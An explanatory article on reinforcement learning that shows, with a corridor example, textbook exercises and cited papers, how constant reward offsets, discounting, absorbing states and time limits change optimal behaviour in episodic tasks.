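# Why constant reward offsets change optimal behavior in variable-length episodes

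## Rewards, returns and the end of an episode

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, which are numbers it receives after each action. Training favors behavior that collects a large total reward. Suppose a designer adds 5 to every reward. The best behavior stays the same if the task never ends, but it can reverse if the program is able to end the task. For example, a robot that did best by leaving a maze might now do best by staying inside.

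An *offset* is a constant that a designer or a learning procedure adds to every reward before the end of the task. Tasks in which it can matter are common. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) mentions two large families in which the reward is constant until the end: competitive games like chess, go and soccer, and tasks where the aim is to reach a goal as quickly as possible. The constant is usually 0 for a game and −1 for a race to a goal, and a designer who picks another number may end up with a different task without noticing.

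### States, policies and returns

The *agent* is the program that makes the choices, and the *environment* is everything it interacts with. Time runs in steps, numbered from 0. At each step the agent is in some *state*, a description of the situation that contains everything relevant to what can happen next. For a robot in a maze, the state is the square it stands on. The agent takes an *action*, such as moving north, then receives a reward and enters a new state.

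A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. "Go north, or east if there is a wall to the north" is a policy for the maze, though seldom a good one. The rule has to cover squares off the intended route because moves can go wrong. Russell and Norvig show this in *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, with a grid of four columns and three rows where each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise slips sideways. A fixed list of five moves that would reach the goal if none slipped gets there only about 33% of the time. A policy can do better because it gives an action for whatever square the agent lands on.

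Such a problem is formally called a *Markov decision process*. It consists of the states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward function. "Markov" means the probabilities depend on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

The *reward* is a single number per step. The maze robot might receive −1 for every move, or it might receive 0 for every move and +1 for the one that takes it out. The *return* of an episode is the sum of these rewards, with a smaller weight on the later ones:

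G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

Here R₀ is the reward at time step 0, R₁ the reward at time step 1, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 to 1, and a reward is multiplied by it once for each step the reward lies in the future. If γ = 1, there is no discounting, and a robot that receives −1 per move and gets out in twelve moves has a return of −12. If γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes immediately, 9 if it comes one step later, and 7.29 if it comes three steps later. Discounting works like interest, and Russell and Norvig give the equivalent rate as 1/γ − 1, or about 11% per step for γ = 0.9.

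The same policy can produce a different return each time because of chance, so comparisons between policies use the *expected return*, the average over all possible outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the agent's goal as choosing a policy that maximizes the sum of expected rewards. Such a policy is called *optimal*. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward.

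Which policy is optimal depends only on how the policies rank by return. A policy with a return of −50 is optimal if every other policy has a lower return, and raising all returns by the same amount doesn't change the ranking.

### Tasks that end and tasks that do not

A *continuing* task, such as keeping a chemical plant at the right temperature, has no natural end. An *episodic* task is divided into *episodes*, such as single games of chess or single trips through the maze, and each episode starts afresh regardless of how the last one went. Episodes may all have the same length, as in a game of exactly fifty rounds. A constant reward offset can change the optimal behavior in tasks like the maze, where episodes vary in length and the agent's moves help determine how long each one lasts.

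Without discounting, rewards of +1 and +2 per step both give an infinite return in a task that never ends, so comparing the returns does not show which is better. A discount factor γ below 1 makes these returns finite. A reward of +1 per step then has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

The other solution is to guarantee that the episode ends. Russell and Norvig call a policy *proper* if it is certain to reach the end eventually, and γ = 1 is safe to use as long as every policy being compared is proper. But this guarantee is easy to lose. If the agent can earn a positive reward on every step by avoiding the end, some improper policy has an infinite return. They add that the mere existence of improper policies can make the standard algorithms for finding the best policy fail without discounting. They also mention ranking policies by average reward per step,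 but don't analyze that approach.

The formula above covers both episodic and continuing tasks if we treat the end of an episode as entry into an *absorbing state*. Every action in this state leads back to it and, by convention, gives a reward of zero. A three-step episode with rewards +1, +1, +1 then becomes +1, +1, +1 followed by endless zeros. The extra zeros don't change the return, which is 3 when γ = 1 and 2.71 when γ = 0.9.

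As arithmetic the zeros are harmless, but they also fix what it is worth to be finished. An agent that ends the episode gives up all the rewards it could still have collected and gets zeros in exchange. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether those rewards would have added up to more or less than zero. An offset moves the rewards before the end and leaves the zeros where they are, so it changes the terms of the trade. (In a task that never ends there is no such trade to make, and every policy gains or loses the same amount.)

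Researchers often state only briefly that they assume zero reward after an episode ends. Knox and colleagues, for instance, assume unless they state otherwise that their tasks have no discounting and that episodes stop in terminal states, "after which only 0 reward can be received".

The convention needs more care when a program learns its rewards from people's preferences, because the preferences may not determine the level of the rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a case in which adding a constant to the learned function doesn't change how well it fits the preferences. But if the function is then used as a reward in tasks of varying length, the constant can determine whether ending the episode is desirable. One remedy in the paper is to explicitly include the endless steps from the absorbing state to itself, each with a reward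 of 0, which turns these tasks into continuing ones.

### A corridor with two exits

An eight-square corridor is enough to show behavior reversing in both directions. The agent starts one move to the right of a pit and six moves to the left of a goal.

| −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pit (−10) | start | | | | | | goal (+10) |

On each step, the agent moves one square left or right, or stands still. Moves never fail. Every step gives the same *step reward*, r, including standing still and the move that ends the episode. That last move also gives an *exit reward*, which is −10 for the pit and +10 for the goal. The agent is then in the absorbing state and receives nothing more.

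With r = −1, for example, the walk to the goal gives a reward of −1 five times and then +9, while the step into the pit gives −11. Discounting weights the two exit rewards differently because the exits lie at different distances. A direct walk reaches the goal on the sixth move, at time step 5, so the goal's exit reward is multiplied by γ⁵, while the reward for stepping straight into the pit, at time step 0, is multiplied by 1.

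Adding an offset c to each step's reward in the corridor has the same effect as raising r by c, since each step gives r once and the exit rewards don't change. We can therefore study the effect of an offset by varying r.

When r = 0, the agent should walk right to the goal, because the +10 there is the only positive reward in the corridor. If γ is below 1, it should go directly, since each step of delay reduces its return. If γ = 1, it has no reason to hurry, because its return is 10 whether it leaves at once or stands still for a thousand steps first.

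If r is very negative, the agent should step left into the pit. It receives −10 there but incurs the step penalty only once. Reaching the goal would earn 10 but take five more steps, and standing still would incur the penalty forever. The goal's terminal reward is still 20 higher than the pit's, but the penalties for the five extra steps outweigh that difference. This is *early termination*, in which the agent ends the episode quickly, even by failing, because further steps would reduce its return more than the failure does.

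A positive r has the opposite effect. If γ = 1, any positive r means the agent should never leave the corridor, because each further step adds to its return and nothing limits the number of steps. It can stand still or pace between the start and the square before the goal, and the return is the same. *Stalling* means avoiding the end of the episode, including the intended goal, because further steps yield more reward than finishing. An agent that stalls stays out of the pit, which may look like progress if only failures are counted, but it never reaches the goal.

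Discounting makes stalling less attractive because an endless run of rewards then has a finite sum. With γ below 1, stalling is better than reaching the goal only if the positive offset r is large enough. The task's *switching values* are the values of r at which two policies are equally good and the best policy changes from one to the other.

The corridor is artificial, but the same pattern appears when moves are unreliable. Russell and Norvig's slippery grid has two exits, worth +1 and −1, and every other square carries a reward of −0.04, so an agent that reaches the +1 after ten steps has a return of 0.6. They also work out the best policy for other values of that small reward. At −1.6284 or less, the agent should head for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1. At moderately negative values, it should take the shortest route to the +1 and risk slipping into the −1 on the way. Just below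 zero, it should avoid that risk by heading directly away from the −1 when next to it, even though this means walking into a wall quite a few times. Above zero, it should avoid both exits forever. When moves are unreliable, the step reward therefore also determines how much risk the agent should take to save time, which the corridor example doesn't show.

The timing of the exit reward varies between such examples, which can affect comparisons of their numbers. Russell and Norvig attach rewards to squares instead of moves, so the exit reward comes one time step after the reward of the last ordinary square. In the corridor, both arrive on the same step. The totals agree without discounting, but discounting multiplies the exit reward in Russell and Norvig's version by one more factor of γ.

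In *gridworld.py*, a program from a set of UC Berkeley course projects, DeNero and Klein call the step reward the "living reward". Their code initially sets it to 0, although a comment beside it describes a negative reward for leaving an ordinary square. Swarthmore College's *Project 3* includes an exercise that uses a grid-world program of the same name, on a map with a close exit worth +1, a distant exit worth +10 and a cliff worth −10. For each of five behaviors, such as heading for the distant exit while keeping clear of the cliff, students must find a discount factor, a level of random slipping and a living reward that make it optimal, or say that it is impossible. The last behavior is to avoid both exits and the cliff, and a large enough living reward produces it.

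## Testing whether an offset can change the best policy

An offset can change the best policy only if it changes the returns of different policies by different amounts. The amount a given offset adds to a return depends only on the discount factor and the number of steps in the episode. So we can often tell that an offset is harmless without knowing the other rewards.

Sutton and Barto's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, sets this problem in Exercises 3.15 and 3.16 of its second edition. The first uses a grid world that never ends, with positive rewards for goals, negative rewards for running into the edge, and zero otherwise. Readers must say whether the signs of these rewards matter "or only the intervals between them", and prove that adding a constant c to all the rewards adds a constant to the values of all states. In the second, they must say whether adding c would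 have any effect in an episodic task such as maze running, and give an example.

### Tasks that never end

With γ below 1, adding c to every reward in a continuing task gives a new return G′:

G′ = (R₀ + c) + γ(R₁ + c) + γ²(R₂ + c) + … = G + c(1 + γ + γ² + …) = G + c/(1 − γ)

For γ = 0.9 and c = 5, every return rises by 50. Every state's value therefore rises by 50 under every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The answer to the first exercise is that only the intervals between rewards matter.

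A blog post, *Optimal value function of shifted rewards*, proves the same result from the *Bellman optimality equation*, which sets the value of an action equal to the expected immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. If the offset c raises the value of every action by k, the left side of the equation rises by k, and the right side rises by c from the immediate reward and by γk from the next state. The two sides stay equal if k = c + γk, which gives k = c/(1 − γ). Equivalently, *Relative Value Learning* (2026) shows that adding (1 − γ)c to every reward raises every value by c. It also shows that the *advantage* of each action, which is how far its value exceeds the policy's average value in that state, doesn't change.

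This second proof requires the next state's value to rise by k even when that state is the absorbing state, so the agent would have to keep receiving c forever after the task ends. The blog post gives an example with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, from which a designer subtracts 1. In theory, the agent should now also receive −1 on every step after the goal. In practice, the program stops the episode at the goal, so the agent faces a different task, with a penalty only for each step before the goal. The post adds that the designer may want this, since it encourages the agent to hurry.

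In a continuing task, an offset can make the best policy harder to find even when it doesn't change which policy is best. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) report in *Reward Centering* that adding a constant to the rewards makes standard methods perform much worse in such tasks. Subtracting the average reward removes the problem.

### Episodes of different lengths

Now suppose the episode ends after T steps. The agent receives its rewards at time steps 0 to T − 1, so the offset adds only T terms:

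G′ = G + c(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) = G + c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

If γ = 1, every weight is 1 and the offset adds cT.

T can vary by chance even under a single policy, so we take the average. The *discounted lifetime*, L, is the expected sum of the discount weights of all steps before the end. It equals the expected number of steps when γ = 1. For any γ, then,

**new value = old value + c·L**

The two exercises differ only because the discounted lifetime L depends on the policy. If policies A and B have lifetimes L_A and L_B, an offset c changes A's lead over B by c(L_A − L_B). A positive offset therefore favors the policy with the longer discounted lifetime, and a negative offset favors the one with the shorter.

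The corridor from the previous section shows both reversals. The table gives the value of the start square under three policies, with γ = 0.9 and an original step reward of 0.

| Policy | L | No offset | c = +2 | c = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step into the pit | 1 | −10 | −8 | **−15** |
| Walk to the goal | 4.69 | **5.90** | 15.28 | −17.52 |
| Stand still forever | 10 | 0 | **20** | −50 |

Discounting limits how much lifetimes can differ. With γ = 0.9, an episode of 60 steps has a discounted lifetime of 9.98 and an endless one has a discounted lifetime of 10, so an offset gives the agent hardly any reason to prefer one to the other. With γ = 1, the difference is infinite.

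De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026) give the same explanation in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* for why one can't simply subtract the average reward in episodic tasks. The effect of the shift depends on how much of the episode remains, which varies across states and actions.

*RL Solutions Chap3*, a set of worked answers to the textbook, gives two examples of what can happen with a positive constant c. One agent prefers to stay in a maze, and another prefers to win at tic-tac-toe after the maximum number of turns. The tic-tac-toe agent may even prefer a draw to a win. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a draw 0, with no discounting. The player who moves first can win in three moves or draw in five, for returns of 1 + 3c and 5c, so the draw is better if c is above 0.5.

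Trained systems respond to this incentive. *ProRL* (2026) describes a method for training a recommender system that chooses a path of several items. The step rewards had a positive bias, so longer paths collected more reward. To counter this, the researchers tried fixed offsets from 0 to −1 and tracked the average path length over the first ten rounds of training. With an offset near 0, the model quickly converged to paths of about 10 items, the maximum. The researchers found the workable range of offsets "extremely narrow", even with a single type of reward.

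### An offset as a fine or prize for ending

When γ is below 1, we can write the offset's contribution to an episode of T steps as two parts:

c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) = c/(1 − γ) − γ^T · c/(1 − γ)

The first part is what the offset would add if the task never ended. It is the same for every policy, so we can ignore it when comparing policies. The second part is a deduction of c/(1 − γ), discounted as if it came at time step T. **A positive offset therefore acts like a penalty for ending the episode, and a negative offset acts like a bonus for ending it.** An agent that never ends the episode avoids the penalty. If it does end the episode, the discounted penalty is smaller the later it comes, so a positive offset favors delay.

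The penalty for ending an episode equals the value of the offsets the agent would have received if it had gone on forever. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) uses the same equivalence to assign any value V to the end of an episode, by giving the agent (1 − γ)V on every step in the absorbing state. If V = c/(1 − γ), the agent receives c per step, which is exactly what an ordinary offset leaves out after the episode ends.

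The fine is easy to misplace by one step. The last reward comes at time step T − 1, but the fine of c/(1 − γ) comes at time step T, after the episode ends. To include the fine in the last reward, we multiply it by γ, which makes it cγ/(1 − γ).

In the corridor with γ = 0.9, an offset of 2 acts like a penalty of 20 one step after the episode ends, or 18 on the last reward. The goal's exit reward falls from +10 to −8 and the pit's from −10 to −28. Both exits now have negative value and standing still has a value of zero, so the agent should stand still. An offset of −5 acts like a bonus of 45 on the last reward, which makes the goal worth 55 and the pit 35. The goal's 55 comes five steps later than the pit's 35 and is worth only 32.5 at the start, so the pit is better.

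We can check the indexing against the formulas of De Asis and colleagues. They subtract a constant b from every reward except the last, from which they subtract b/(1 − γ) to keep the ranking of policies unchanged. The extra subtraction on the last step is b/(1 − γ) − b = bγ/(1 − γ), which cancels the prize for ending the episode that an offset of −b creates.

This reading has no direct equivalent for γ = 1, because c/(1 − γ) grows without limit as γ approaches 1. A finite fine wouldn't work either, because without discounting it lowers the return by the same amount after three steps as after three hundred. An agent that has to finish eventually would therefore have no reason to delay. The undiscounted case needs the simpler formula cT.

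In some tasks the agent can end the episode only by failing, so a penalty for ending is useful. In one standard test, the agent must keep a pole upright on a moving cart. A designer can give +1 for every step until the pole falls, or 0 for every step and −1 for the fall. With γ below 1, both versions rank all policies identically, because the discounted return from +1 per step equals a constant plus a penalty for falling. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains robots to move, deliberately uses an offset to change incentives, adding a constant positive "survival" reward to every step to discourage premature termination.

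### Conditions that make an offset harmless

In tasks that end, the discounted fine can change the best policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a general condition for changes of this type in episodic tasks: whatever remains at the end must not depend on the agent's actions. The table lists the simplest ways to meet this condition, along with the continuing case. In the last row, the designer adds c once per episode, for example to the final score of a game, instead of on every step.

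| The offset is harmless if | Because | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| the task never ends and γ < 1 | L is 1/(1 − γ) for every policy | the agent finds any way to end the task |
| all episodes have the same length | every policy receives the offset equally often, with the same weights | success or failure can end an episode early |
| the agent can't influence when episodes end | L is the same for every policy | some action or place makes an early end even slightly more likely |
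| the agent receives c exactly once per episode, γ = 1, and every episode ends | every return changes by exactly c | γ is below 1, or the agent can avoid the end |

**Equal length.** Murphy's overview calls tasks whose episodes have a fixed, known length finite-horizon problems. *Machine Learning Worksheet 6*, from the Technical University of Munich, adapts the first textbook exercise to an undiscounted "episodic task of length τ". In such a task, adding c to every reward raises a state's value by c for each remaining step. States near the beginning gain more than states near the end, but at any given time step all policies gain the same amount.

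A time limit doesn't guarantee equal length. If episodes stop after 50 steps at the latest but the agent can leave the maze after 12, the offset still rewards or punishes leaving. To prevent this, the designer has to keep every episode running until step 50. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* describes forcing all tasks to have a fixed horizon as common practice when learning rewards from human preferences. It suggests that one reason may be that a standard method performs poorly in tasks of varying length unless researchers include the steps after the end.

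A constant offset doesn't change the best policy if the agent has no influence on when episodes end, even if their lengths vary. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of breaking down after each step, whatever the agent does, and γ = 1. The expected number of steps is 10 under every policy, so an offset of 5 adds 50 to every policy's value. If one way of running the machine raises the chance to 11%, its expected lifetime falls to 9.09 steps and the offset adds only about 45.5 to that policy's value, 4.5 less than before. The agent can also influence the end indirectly, for example by choosing a hot room where breakdowns are more common, even though no single action causes a breakdown.

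If policies have the same average episode length, a constant offset doesn't change their ranking when γ = 1, but it can when γ is lower. Suppose one policy always takes 10 steps, while another takes 5 or 15 with equal probability, so both average 10. With γ = 0.9, their average discounted lifetimes are 6.51 and 6.02, because early steps have more weight than late ones. A positive offset therefore favors the policy that always takes 10 steps.

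Chess programs usually receive a reward only at the end of the game, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A designer might add 1 to each reward to avoid negative numbers, which makes them 2, 1 and 0. With γ = 1, this doesn't change the best policy as long as every game ends. With γ = 0.99, it can make a quick draw better than a slow win. A win on move 80 is now worth 2 × 0.99⁷⁹, or 0.90, while a draw on move 5 is worth 0.99⁴, or 0.96. Under the original rewards, the win was worth 0.45 and the draw was worth 0.

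A positive bonus at the end encourages an early finish when γ is below 1, whereas a positive offset on every step encourages delay. A bonus on the first step doesn't change the best policy at any discount factor, because the first reward always has a weight of 1.

The requirement that every game ends matters even without discounting. Suppose the designer subtracts 1 from the original scores instead, so a win is worth 0, a draw −1 and a loss −2. If the rules allow endless play, a program that shuffles its pieces back and forth forever gets 0, the same as a win.

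Outside these cases, a small offset may still be harmless. For γ below 1, L always lies between 1 and 1/(1 − γ), so the lifetimes of two policies differ by at most γ/(1 − γ). The best policy stays the best if it leads every other policy by more than γ/(1 − γ) times the size of the offset. In the corridor with γ = 0.9 and no step reward, walking to the goal is 5.90 better than standing still, and the lifetimes can differ by at most 9, so any offset between −0.65 and 0.65 is safe. This check is cautious, so somewhat larger offsets may also be safe. With γ = 1 the difference in lifetimes has no such limit, and even a tiny positive offset makes endless stalling the best policy.

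### Multiplying rewards and the rule from utility theory

Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number k never changes the best policy, because every return becomes k times as large, whatever the length of the episode. The zero rewards after the episode ends stay zero. The designer must multiply the exit rewards too, because scaling only the step rewards changes the tradeoff between the two.

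Stanford's *CS234 ProblemSession2 Solutions* rescales rewards to bring a task's values into a convenient range. If all rewards lie between 0 and some maximum, multiplying them by (1 − γ) and dividing by the maximum puts every value between 0 and 1 without changing the optimal policy.

Rescaling rewards so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1 is common but riskier, because it usually includes an offset. In the corridor with a step reward of −1, the possible rewards are −11 for entering the pit, +9 for entering the goal and −1 for any other step. Rescaling turns these into 0, 1 and 0.5. With γ = 0.9, walking to the goal was the best policy before rescaling, with a value of 1.22 against −10 for standing still. After rescaling, walking to the goal has a value of 2.64 and standing still has a value of 5, so the best policy is now to stand still.

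This example breaks the rule, as many people learn it, that "positive linear transformations" of the reward don't matter. Such a transformation replaces each reward R with kR + d, where k is positive. The new value of a state is k times the old value plus d·L, so the rule holds if L is the same for every policy. *RL theory II*, an exercise from Graz University of Technology (Haeusler, 2013), meets this condition by specifying a *continuing* task with γ below 1. The added term is then d/(1 − γ) for every policy, so the rule is correct.

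*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, lists in its abstract the "positive linear transformation familiar from utility theory" among the changes that preserve the optimal policy. Utility theory assigns a number to each complete outcome of a decision, and adding a constant to all those numbers doesn't change which outcome is preferred. In reinforcement learning, the counterpart of a utility is the return of the whole episode. Adding d to every episode's return doesn't change the optimal policy, but adding d to every reward adds it once per step, which changes the return of a long episode more than that of a short one.

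*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a change to the rewards shifts all returns from a given state by the same constant exactly when it is *potential-based shaping*. This adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to each reward, where Φ assigns a number to every state. If Φ is −c/(1 − γ) in every state, including the absorbing state, the added term equals c on every step, which is a constant offset. But this requires the agent to keep receiving c after the episode ends, which doesn't happen in an ordinary episodic task.

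The rule needs no such condition for single-step decisions, because every episode has length 1 and an offset adds the same amount to every choice. According to *Optimal value function of shifted rewards*, the 1999 paper cites von Neumann's work on utility for this case. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* describes a similar case among learned functions. If an agent picks the action with the highest learned score in its current state, instead of treating the scores as rewards, adding a constant to all of them never changes its choice.

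## Deciding what the end of an episode is worth

An offset can change the best policy because it leaves the absorbing state's reward at zero. Most programs represent the endless series of zero rewards in that state as a single value of zero. Grześ (2017) explains in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that planning and learning algorithms have to set a terminal state's value to zero because the agent takes no actions and receives no rewards there. The code that sets this value is separate from the reward function, so it is easy to change one and forget the other.

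Adding a constant c to every reward doesn't change optimal behavior if the agent also receives c on every step in the absorbing state, after the episode ends. The table shows this case for the corridor with γ = 0.9 and an original step reward of 0.

| Policy | No offset | c = +2, also after the end | c = −5, also after the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step into the pit | −10 | 10 | −60 |
| Walk to the goal | **5.90** | **25.90** | **−44.10** |
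| Stand still forever | 0 | 20 | −50 |

Each column differs from the first by 10c, so walking to the goal is always best. When the absorbing state's reward stayed at zero, one of these two offsets made standing still the best choice and the other made the pit the best choice.

To get this result, the program can give the terminal state a value of c/(1 − γ) instead of zero, without running the absorbing state forever. De Asis and colleagues point out that the agent still returns to a starting state.

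Whether to move the zero depends on what the rewards stand for. If −1 per step is the cost of fuel, a robot that has finished burns no fuel, so zero is right. If the designer only wanted to avoid negative numbers, the end should move with everything else. (Learned rewards raise the same question, since a learning procedure may never fit a reward for the absorbing state.)

### A theorem about death and the reward range

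Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a stark version of this effect in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Their agent, AIμ, is a mathematical idealization that no computer could run. It chooses the policy with the highest expected discounted return, using the exact probability of everything that can follow from its actions.

At each step AIμ takes an action and receives a *percept*, which is an observation and a reward. The probabilities of the possible percepts normally sum to 1, but the paper allows them to sum to less. If they sum to 0.9, there is a 10% chance that no percept arrives. Without one, the agent can't act again, because its policy takes the latest percept as input. The paper defines this as death.

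This definition implies a reward for dying without stating one. The paper constructs a second environment in which the missing probability leads to a death state that the agent never leaves and where every reward is 0. It proves that each policy has the same value in both environments, so an action that leads to certain death has a value of 0.

Two theorems follow. Both assume that the agent knows the environment, that rewards are bounded, and that at least one available action has a nonzero value.

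- If no reward is negative, AIμ never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death. Such an action is worth 0, and the action with a nonzero value must be worth more than 0.
- If all rewards are negative and some action leads to certain immediate death, AIμ takes such an action. It is worth 0, and every action that doesn't lead to certain death is worth less.

Subtracting 1 from rewards between 0 and 1 moves them to between −1 and 0, which turns death from the worst outcome into the best. Suppose the agent would receive 0.7 on every step if it lived, with γ = 0.9. Living is worth 7 and dying is worth 0. After the subtraction, living is worth −3 and dying is still worth 0. If the reward in the death state also fell, from 0 to −1 on every step, dying would be worth −10 and living would still be the better choice.

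The shifted range includes 0, but the second theorem requires strictly negative rewards. An agent that could live forever with a reward of 0 at every step would have no reason to prefer death.

A mortal agent faces an episodic task, so the reversal is the same one that occurs in a maze. Martin and colleagues call it "very unusual", though, because positive linear transformations of the reward normally leave behavior unchanged.

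The theorems don't cover rewards of mixed sign or actions that only risk ending the episode. A simple calculation extends them to one risky case. If the agent receives r on every step and dies with probability p after each, its value is r/(1 − γ(1 − p)). With γ = 0.9 and r = 1, this is 10 for p = 0 and 5.26 for p = 0.1, so the agent should avoid danger. With r = −1, the values are −10 and −5.26, so it should seek danger.

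The paper also studies AIXI, a counterpart of AIμ that has to learn its environment and can behave differently as a result. Under some conditions on the environment, AIXI's estimated probability of death falls to zero along the history it lives through, even when the danger is real, because it only observes steps that it survived. The estimate need not fall for actions it has never tried. If AIXI has always stayed away from a cliff, it may still believe that jumping is fatal, so it can still see jumping as a way to end the episode. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds on this work and describes death as one interpretation of the missing probability.

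### Restarting instead of stopping

Many agents begin a new episode as soon as the last one ends. A delivery robot that drops off one parcel can collect the next, so finishing early gives it time for more deliveries rather than steps with zero reward. A designer can then rank policies by their average reward per step over an endless series of episodes.

Suppose the corridor agent returns to the start immediately and at no cost after reaching either exit. The walk to the goal takes six steps and gives 10 + 6r, so the averages are:

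- **Walk to the goal:** 10/6 + r per step
- **Stand still:** r per step
- **Step into the pit:** −10 + r per step

All three averages contain r exactly once, so no step reward can change their order, and walking to the goal is always best. Offsets don't change the order under discounting either, because the series never ends.

The average reward is of little use if the episode leads to an absorbing state instead. De Asis and colleagues note that every policy that eventually ends the episode then has an average reward of zero, because the rewards before the end are averaged with an endless run of zeros.

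Restarts make the offset harmless, but they can change which policy is best. Suppose the corridor has another exit, worth +4, two moves from the start. In a single episode with γ = 1 and r = 0, the agent should walk to the goal for a reward of 10. With restarts, it should use the nearer exit, which gives 2 per step, compared with 1.67 for the goal.

The difference is that each step now delays the next episode. A designer can reproduce this effect in a single episode by subtracting the best available reward rate, 2 per step here, at every step. With r = −2, the nearer exit gives 4 − 4 = 0 and the goal gives 10 − 12 = −2, so the nearer exit is again better.

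Restarts protect against offsets only if the agent receives the offset on every time step, including those spent restarting. If carrying the robot back to the start takes four steps with no reward, the goal gives an average of (10 + 6r)/10 per step and the pit gives (−10 + r)/5. At r = 3, standing still is best, with 3 per step against 2.8 for the goal. At r = −8, the pit is best, with −3.6 against −3.8 for the goal. The four steps without reward act like a short visit to the absorbing state. If the agent receives r on those steps as well, the averages become 1 + r for the goal and −2 + r for the pit, so the offset no longer changes which behavior is best.

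### Ending an episode with a discount of zero

Training programs usually do restart the agent, but they don't let it count rewards from the next episode. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) shows how to express this through the discount factor alone. Each move between states gets its own discount, and a reward's weight is the product of the discounts on all the moves before it. If one of these discounts is 0, every later reward has a weight of 0.

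White's example is a chain of three states with a reward of −1 per step. Moving right from the third state returns the agent to the first. If the discount on that move is 0, later rewards don't count, and the task is an ordinary episodic one that needs no absorbing state. If the discount is the same as on other moves, later rewards count as usual, and the task is a continuing one with restarts.

The discount can also lie between 0 and 1. White tests this with a simulated taxi that has to fetch a passenger and drive to a destination. Each step gives a reward of −1, except a successful pickup or drop-off, and turning adds a penalty, which is larger with the passenger aboard. With a discount of 0 at the pickup, the taxi takes the route to the passenger with the smallest penalty, arrives facing an inconvenient direction, and finishes with a total reward of −8. With a discount of 0.1, the penalties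 for later turns count a little, so the taxi approaches from a better direction and finishes with −7.7.

Where the designer sets the discount to 0 matters. White also tries a version where the discount is 0 whenever the taxi is at the pickup point with the passenger aboard, not just at the moment of pickup. The taxi collects the passenger, then drives one square away and back forever. Each return to the pickup point excludes all later penalties from the calculation, and the penalty for going back is only 2.6, less than for driving to the destination. The misplaced zero causes early termination in the calculation, although the taxi still incurs a penalty at every step.

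### Cut-offs that are not part of the task

Gymnasium is a widely used library of test environments, and a page of its documentation, Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, distinguishes two ways an episode can end. *Termination* means the task itself is over, for example because a robot reached its goal or fell down. *Truncation* means a condition outside the task stopped the episode, typically a limit on the number of steps. A robot that was walking well when the limit came would have kept collecting rewards, so the value of its last state isn't zero.

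This affects learning because most algorithms use *bootstrapping*, which means updating one estimate with the help of another. After each step, the program moves its estimate of the current state's value toward a target:

- **After an ordinary step or a truncation:** reward + γ × estimated value of the next state
- **After a termination:** reward only

Older versions of the library gave programs a single main signal, "done", for both kinds of ending, and many programmers treated every "done" as a termination. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a common learning algorithm) on 21 July 2022 handled the difference correctly. Since version 0.26, the library has returned two signals, "terminated" and "truncated", and only "terminated" should remove the next state's value from the target.

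Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) explain in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* what an agent learns if the program treats a cut-off as a real end. An agent that can't see a clock experiences time-outs as random events. If the agent stays in its first state for a whole episode of T steps, that state appears to have a 1/T chance of ending the episode on each step, but if the agent always moves away, the chance appears to be zero.

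With γ = 0.99 and a time limit of 100 steps, standing still in the corridor is worth r/(1 − 0.99) = 100r if the program bootstraps at the cut-off. If the program treats the cut-off as a terminal state, one update in a hundred leaves out future reward, and the estimate settles at r/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50r.

The mistake halves the apparent return from a constant step reward, whether the reward is positive or negative. With r = −1, standing still seems to return −50 instead of −100, because waiting for the time limit now counts as another way to end the episode. A route to the goal with a return of −70 would therefore look worse than standing still, even though it is better.

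Treating time-outs as ends can also make an offset harmful when every episode has the same length. An end appears more likely in states where the agent often happens to be at the cut-off, so a positive offset makes those states look worse than others. This apparent likelihood also shifts with the agent's behavior, which is a problem for programs that learn from a store of past steps. Pardo and colleagues tested this in a grid with a reward of −1 per step and a limit of 200 steps. Performance fell quickly as the store grew when the program treated time-outs as ends. Bootstrapping at time-outs made learning much faster, and the size of the store then hardly mattered.

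### Deadlines that are part of the task

Some tasks do stop at a fixed time, such as a game with a hundred rounds. The time limit is then a termination, and nothing after it counts. But the state has to include the time remaining, because the best action in the same position can differ between round 3 and round 93.

Suppose the corridor has a real limit of 100 steps, with γ = 1 and r = 0.01. An agent that sees the clock should stand still for 94 steps and then walk to the goal, for a return of 11. Walking there at once gives 10.06, and standing still to the end gives 1. Waiting first is best for *any* positive r, because the agent collects all 100 step rewards and the goal's reward too. It still stalls, but it doesn't give up the goal. (If moves could fail, it would have to leave earlier to be safe.)

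An agent without a clock can't do this if it always takes the same action in the same square. It has to choose between walking to the goal, for a total reward of 10 + 6r, and standing still, for a total of 100r, so it should give up the goal if r is above about 0.106.

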